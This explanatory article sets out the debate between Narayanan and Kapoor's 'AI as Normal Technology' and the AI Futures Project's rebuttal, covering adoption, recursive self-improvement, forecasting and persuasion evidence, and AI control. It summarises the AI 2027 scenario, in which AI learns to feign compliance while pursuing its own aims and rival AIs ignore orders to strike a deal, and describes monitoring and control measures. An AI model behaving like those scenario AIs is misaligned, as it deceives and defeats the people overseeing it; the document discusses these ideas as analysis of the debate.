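# "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology": the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

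## The two positions behind the exchange

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a long blog post from the summer of 2025 about how fast artificial intelligence will change the world and how seriously governments should take its dangers. It argues against "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. The Knight Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, published the essay on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades, roughly as electricity did. The AI Futures Project, a research group in California, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, after which comparisons with technologies like electricity would no longer hold.

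Readers usually credit the rebuttal to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as his. But the writers call themselves "we" and mention "SA" as one member of the team, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area. Alexander's own accounts of his role fit this. In *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, he said he had been helping with the group's blog, sometimes as author and sometimes as co-author. Later, in *Open Thread 412*, he stressed that he was not an employee, did not represent the organisation and just rewrote some of its drafts. It seems safest to read the rebuttal as the group's position, probably in Alexander's prose.

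The AI Futures Project began work on "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" two days after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded on 9 September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, so the AI Futures Project's reply appeared between those dates. Most of the guide restates and clarifies Narayanan and Kapoor's original thesis.

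### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. All three uses express the view that AI is a tool. They think people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They object that both utopian and dystopian writing tends to treat AI as something close to a separate species. They present their prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

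The prediction depends on separating three things that people tend to group together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product. Diffusion is the slower process in which people and organisations start using the product and reorganise their work around it, sometimes changing laws and social norms as well. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from legal practice: a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. Narayanan's slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's title, divides diffusion further into early adoption and adaptation, and gives individuals making simple apps with AI as an example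 of early adoption.

Deployment is different from diffusion. Deploying a capability means making it available to users in a product, which a company can now do for hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that instant deployment has removed one bottleneck and probably made diffusion slightly faster. But users still have to learn what the product is good for, and firms still have to change how they work. Some changes also need many parties to act together, and those are the least predictable.

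Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a long causal chain runs from an increase in AI capability to an effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when someone deploys a system, not when a laboratory develops it. They regard this claim as the core of their thesis. It implies that people can intervene at many points along the chain. The essay's examples include the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge to which automated trading may have contributed. It led to circuit breakers and other new curbs on trading. If the chain is as long as they think, the speed of research matters much less than most of the debate assumes.

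In keeping with this view, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to safety relies mainly on control and on defences outside the model, though they see a use for alignment. Alignment means training an AI system so that its aims and conduct match what people intend. Control means limiting what the system can do, whatever its aims, through monitoring, auditing and restricted access. They write in the guide that achieving control without alignment does not seem particularly hard.

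Some readers took "normal" to mean that AI would be dull or its effects easy to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both readings in the guide. Cars and social media had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology itself, and they expect the same of AI. They cite AI companions and chatbot-related mental health crises as surprises that have already arrived. They advise treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and deny that they are dividing technologies into normal and abnormal. They mean all the technologies that people call AI, not only large language models, which is why their title has no "a" before "normal". They concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that their claim is weak enough to strike many readers as almost a tautology, but they say it has content because people who expect superintelligence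 reject it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, and when some readers warmed to the essay after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, they said these readers had misunderstood it. They added that, by the same logic, a breakthrough should not count against their thesis. This makes the thesis hard to test by watching what new models can do, and the relevant evidence is instead how people use AI and what effects it has.

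### What the AI Futures Project expects

The AI Futures Project's central idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), and it remained theoretical for over half a century. But by 2026, a company named Recursive was working solely on it, and the leading AI developers were also strongly interested.

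The group measures the acceleration with what it calls a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it. The figure accounts for the time experiments take to run, but covers only progress from better algorithms. The group counts this as about half of current AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. Returns still diminish, because the multiplier is a relative speed. Suppose human researchers could halve the cost of training a given model every year, and would run out of improvements after five to ten years. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and the researchers' AI systems would reach the same limits after roughly 18 to 37 days.

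The group expects the loop to end in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The rebuttal puts the start of the loop "sometime in the next 2 - 10 years", so between 2027 and 2035, and cites the group's separate forecasts for the reasons. The group calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, since models produced by such a loop would make any list of things AI cannot do obsolete. It has revised its dates several times since. On 10 November 2026 it published an update under the heading "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The year 2027 is the early end of the rebuttal's range.

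The group had already told this forecast as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It came out two weeks before the essay. In the scenario a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds models mainly to speed up AI research. Early in 2026 its Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by January 2027 Agent-2 can triple the pace. China, which is short of advanced chips, steals Agent-2 in February. According to the summary of the later chapters in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), OpenBrain's AI overtakes the best human programmers in March, and progress becomes too fast for people to track. Meanwhile the AI learns to appear compliant while it pursues its own aims. During 2027 the systems surpass all humans at all tasks, and the story ends with a choice on which humanity's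 future depends. In the worst branch the American and Chinese AIs ignore their orders to defend against one another and make a deal instead. The scenario also allows for survival, in which a mediocre control system helps give humanity enough time to muddle through. The authors describe the pace as roughly their median guess and think progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

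### The dispute over the reference class

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases they use to judge how likely something new is or how fast it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor use earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and the internet. They discuss electricity most fully in their essay, drawing on the work of the economic historian Paul A. David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. This required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers, which firms could find only by experiment. Computers and the internet also took decades, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

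The AI Futures Project thinks the comparison with the dynamo fails because AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a human, that a lawyer can consult it like a paralegal. On this view, AI can fit into existing jobs without the rebuilding that factories needed to use electricity. It can also do research, including research on AI. Even if true superintelligence proves impossible, the group expects systems as capable as the brightest humans, working many times faster and available in any quantity. The closest analogy would be the sudden arrival of a vast number of new experts, and there is no historical case of that from which to estimate the pace of change.

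Narayanan and Kapoor reject the analogy with people. They think that humans owe their power to their tools and that AI is another such tool, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. They also think that recursive self-improvement would not overcome the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. In the guide, they argue that these obstacles lie outside the systems, so a better technical design cannot remove them. The AI Futures Project had already argued that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it on those obstacles too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

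The choice of precedents depends on this last point. The history of electrification is good evidence of how long people take to reorganise their work around a tool that cannot help them do it. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that can plan the new factory layout and train the staff, and the two sides disagree about how much of that work AI can take over. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has no completed case to learn from, so it has to extrapolate trends and build models. Its own range of two to ten years shows how loosely those methods constrain the answer.

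Narayanan and Kapoor are selective about precedent. They write that there is "no useful reference class" for catastrophic AI risk, and they reject numerical estimates of it on that ground. This is compatible with using electricity as a precedent for AI's adoption, since the speed at which factories adopted electric motors is on record and an AI catastrophe has never happened. But a reader who doubts that electricity is a good precedent for AI's risks will probably doubt it for AI's adoption too. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Elsewhere in the guide they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

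Some people reject the comparison with electricity without expecting superintelligence. In June 2025, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* discussed the essay alongside AI 2027 and objected to the word "normal", arguing that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The question of whether AI is normal was still open nearly a year later, when Thompson (2026) called it the fundamental one in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

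### The six theses

The rebuttal's writers say that their strongest response to Narayanan and Kapoor is everything the group has published. For a more direct answer they pick out six theses from the essay and argue against each. The formulations are the group's own, and Narayanan and Kapoor locate the main points of disagreement elsewhere. In paraphrase, the six are:

1. Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.
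2. Strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is either a meaningless idea or an impossible one.
4. Control is enough to deal with the risks, even without alignment.
5. Policymakers can set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority.
6. Society should not prepare for risks that are still too far off.

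## How fast AI spreads and improves

Of the first two theses on the AI Futures Project's list, one is about how quickly people adopt existing AI and the other is about how quickly AI can improve. Both sides have plenty of figures on adoption, and most of these are compatible because they measure different things.

### Cautious institutions and bold users

Narayanan and Kapoor start with uses of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes at length, they draw on their earlier study of about 50 applications used to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these applications rely on regression and other simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none use transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this slow adoption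 to safety, since it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave everywhere it might be used. Their example is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people make little use of AI in ordinary work. In one study, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

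The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a vendor and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just ask ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also points out that millions of people went back to trusting Grok to answer their questions after it called itself "MechaHitler".

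In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that citing such figures confuses deployment with diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

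The two figures for doctors could both be right, because "clinical decision-making" is a much broader category than second opinions on a diagnosis. It could include having a chatbot check a treatment plan for red flags, as the AI Futures Project's own doctor does. Neither percentage shows how often doctors use AI this way or how often it changes the treatment. The figure for "thinking" models supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it first appears to. They report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change overcame at least that barrier.

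Spending on AI has grown quickly. The AI Futures Project suggested that what users will pay for AI might be the simplest measure of how much it matters to them. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Neither figure shows how evenly use is spread, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of the growth.

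The AI Futures Project's scenario requires adoption by AI laboratories, governments and the military, not by the average employee. The group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a contract barely counts as deployment and does not count as diffusion.

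The evidence on laboratories is much stronger. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to its codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Engineers now mostly direct and review what Claude writes. This change took about fifteen months and is diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's own sense.

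Narayanan thinks that even software engineering has barely started to adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made writing and debugging instantaneous but changed nothing else, engineers would work at most 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic has run into a version of this limit, since human review of code has become a bottleneck.

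Besides habit, he offered unreliability as a reason for slow adoption. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might score 70% on a test because it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, or because it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A business can use the first kind of agent but would struggle to use the second, even though both get the same score on the usual benchmarks. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy rose sharply. The newest models still fall short in other ways. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

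This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of Narayanan's case. He lists reliability, along with regulation and the tacit knowledge of professions, among the barriers that no lab will overcome. But reliability is a property of the AI system, and he hopes it will keep improving. To the extent that unreliability slows adoption, more reliable models should speed it up.

### Learning to drive and proving it is safe

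Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI progress has "speed limits." They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Cars improve through a similar loop. Better technology lets them drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data, which improves the technology. But the loop has taken over two decades because safety limits how much larger each round can be than the last.

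The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that AI takes longer because it is less data-efficient, meaning it learns less from each hour of experience. The group expects data efficiency to improve along with other AI skills, and sees no reason for it to stop at the human level.

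This seems right about how both human and mechanical drivers learn, but it leaves out the time needed to show that a driver is safe. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a self-driving system causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. If the true rate is *p* deaths per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, which statisticians call the rule of three. With *p* at one in 100 million, the cars must cover about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

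Data efficiency doesn't shorten the testing. A system that drove perfectly after twenty hours of practice would still need the 300 million miles. A thousand cars covering 100,000 miles a year each would take three years. Ten thousand would take under four months, but someone would first have to allow that many unproven cars onto the road, which is the restriction Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Human drivers, on the other hand, get a licence after a short test, without having to drive 300 million miles first. This is partly because authorities have long experience of human drivers as a group, and partly because one bad driver endangers only the people nearby, while a software fault may be present in every car in a fleet. Regulators could also judge a system by events more common than deaths, such as injuries. If injuries were a hundred times as common, the same test would take a hundredth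 of the miles. The amount of proof required is therefore partly a choice, and a government in a hurry could require less.

"AI as Normal Technology" extends the argument to science and social policy, where new knowledge may require drug trials or experiments on whole economies. The AI Futures Project treats social knowledge as a skill like any other and notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. A sufficiently data-efficient AI might well learn a lot about people that way, but it would not learn the long-term effects of a drug nobody has taken. Even Anthropic, which expects AI to speed up much of science, accepts that intelligence alone cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

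### The dispute over self-improvement

AI research has fewer obstacles of this kind, since researchers can run many experiments on computers and no regulator has to approve each one. Narayanan and Kapoor gave AI research little space in their essay. They noted that the number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but doubted that more papers meant more progress. They cited a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. They expected AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins.

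The AI Futures Project calls this the key point of disagreement, but it accepts the word "gradual", and its models also contain no discontinuities. A continuous exponential curve can still become extremely steep, much as Mount Everest is steep even though each millimetre is only slightly higher than the last.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to external bottlenecks and conceded that self-improvement would count against their thesis, but said the field was nowhere close to achieving it. By the following summer, Narayanan was treating the possibility more seriously. In his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026, he said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some future discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He asked the audience to suppose that a company achieved it within the next year, and said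 it was achievable in the lab.

But he denied that much would follow automatically. "Recursive self-improvement" could mean a system that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which he regards as an elaborate version of what researchers have long done. It could also mean a replacement for the whole worldwide community of AI researchers. AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, so he expects early self-improvement to increase speed and efficiency more readily than creativity. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies any other.

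The AI Futures Project does not predict a discontinuity, which is a problem for "unless and until." If progress speeds up smoothly, there may be no event that shows Narayanan's framework has stopped applying. Even in hindsight, it would be hard to say when he should have abandoned it.

### Evidence from 2026

Much of the evidence on how far AI has sped up AI research comes from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without AI. Self-reports like this are weak evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey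 for its small sample and its framing, among other things.

Anthropic's tests of Claude are more informative, and their results are mixed. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Where the researcher had already made a strong choice, it preferred Claude's only about 20% of the time.

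The most important evidence came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually deep access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

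A doubling may imply a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the report.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
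2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace therefore needs still more labour, maybe ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, though self-reports like these can be unreliable. A tenfold speedup would mean that AI was helping with far more than code, because if even a fifth of researchers' work still took as long as before, they could work at most five times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's account of software engineering, in which AI shortens only the middle third of the job. Cotra and Narayanan could both be right if research at Anthropic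 is very different from ordinary software work, but the step from METR's estimate to Cotra's relies on a simple model and could be far off.

AI did much worse in direct tests of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. With thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tackled questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors reviewed and rejected both results. These samples are small, but they suggest that in 2026 AI was accelerating research mainly by carrying out people's ideas. This is compatible with METR's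 finding and falls well short of a closed loop.

Full automation of AI research would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to expect full automation soon much more strongly than before, but became only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of pace without a matching increase in computing power shows that extra labour can help to some extent even when computing power is short. The shortage could still limit progress later, and the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it will. It is the closest thing in AI research to the external bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

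### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions since April 2025, and press coverage has often muddled them. One reason is that 2027 was the group's modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the single likeliest one. The medians, by which the forecasters gave even odds of its arrival, were later. Another is that the group forecasts several milestones:

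- An *Automated Coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

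The table shows forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the two forecasters with the longest published records. Figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and later figures come from the project's updates during 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, median | 2028 | 2031 |
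| July–August 2025 | AGI, median | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI, median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Events gave some support to the move to later dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April 2026 the group had begun to move its dates earlier again, and METR's report in November led it to move them sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which put reality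 five months ahead of the scenario. They also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. This forecast and their forecast in the table both assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of such an acceleration by November below 4%. The authors tried several other methods, mostly simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. But they say METR's report did the most to change their minds, and most of the evidence behind that report is not public.

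## How capable AI could become, and how to prepare for its risks

The other four theses are about how capable AI can become and how governments should respond. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they doubt that this will produce "superintelligence" in any useful sense, and they base much of their policy advice on that doubt.

### What "more intelligent" means

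Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no clear definition, especially across species, and can't be measured on a single scale. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment, which they think people get from their tools. By that measure, modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

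The AI Futures Project answers by citing a parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017) by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by some measures and smaller by others, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger. The group thinks intelligence works the same way, since there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

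The parody shows that a vague concept can still support clear comparisons. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that AI should be compared with people who use AI. The group jokes that a person standing on top of a train is, in a sense, larger than either one alone. But someone driving the train controls its power, so a lot depends on whether people can keep control of AI as it improves.

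### The limits of forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI easily beats people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but few real-world tasks do. In many other areas, they think people already perform about as well as possible, given the role of chance. Their examples are forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They make the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at either, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools.

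The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist, but sees no reason to put them at the human level. The best person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, and people keep breaking records as methods improve. The group suggests that in 1980, Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits. Philip Tetlock, who began studying forecasters around 1985, then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams did better still. In a footnote, though, the group concedes that the true limit could be exactly where people are now.

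In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability includes the use of tools such as AI, so better AI can improve both sides of the comparison between humans and AI. They also argue that the "irreducible" error in forecasting is not fixed, because better polling, for example, allows better forecasts.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. A forecast of 60% averages 0.22. In general, if the chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Better judgement can shrink only the second term, and the first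 stays the same until the forecaster learns something new. If new information divides these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance, the best possible average falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

AI could therefore beat people by judging the same evidence better or by finding more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained teams with simple tools can already do both nearly as well as possible. But gathering evidence takes people a long time. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, Alexander describes paying $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Even if AI forecasts are no more accurate than the best humans' forecasts, people can afford to use them for far more questions.

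### Forecasting contests in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the closest test of the prediction about teams, comparing ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus picks the bots by their results on separate questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. The professionals get three days for each question and can discuss it. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

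The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

On this test, AI has matched a trained human team, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to their essay, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. The prediction about forecasting by teams is not yet false, but it could soon be, because the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year and may not stop at parity. The test is also broader than the prediction, since it includes questions about petrol prices and car deliveries as well as geopolitics.

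Bots have done better against individuals. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI victory in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that summer at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. But the contest doesn't test human teams, and it has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal.

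ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, put the gap at 0.017 Brier points in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

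However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

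None of these contests includes people with full use of the best AI. Such people could tie with the AI by copying its forecast, so AI can hardly win on this version of the prediction. A more useful question is whether they can improve on the AI's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people can hardly improve on AI in chess. If the same became true of forecasting, people with AI could match the AI only by deferring to it.

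Alexander writes that he has thought about this prediction longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others and has not found a decisive refutation. He thinks they may be right about other skills too if AI levels off near the best humans here, but if it goes far beyond them, he would expect it to do so in other skills as well. He thinks the answer should be clear by about mid-2028.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

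The evidence on persuasion is more striking, but further from what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. Their AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

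Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in their essay why a result like this would not settle the matter. In an earlier study, AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, but they pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. Their prediction is about getting people to act against their own self-interest, for instance by doing something dangerous. Researchers could hardly run that experiment ethically, so this version of the prediction may stay untested.

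But the experiments do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's speed gives it little advantage outside tasks like chess, yet speed seems to matter a lot in written conversation, at least. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage to how quickly it could supply large amounts of information. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could tie with it.

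So far, there is little sign of such an effect outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. A campaign first has to get people's attention, whereas participants in an experiment have already agreed to a conversation.

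### Control without alignment

AI will be easier to control if it never becomes much more capable than people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to disaster, in which a capable AI system gains a great deal of power and people then lose control of it. They think people who expect superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step, and so rely on alignment to make powerful AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from gaining that much power.

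Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from existing engineering. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert people when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker can stop it automatically. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can also monitor more capable ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they think either that person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

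Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training don't depend on the model knowing this. They expect defences like these to protect against misaligned AI too. They add that a system that took orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

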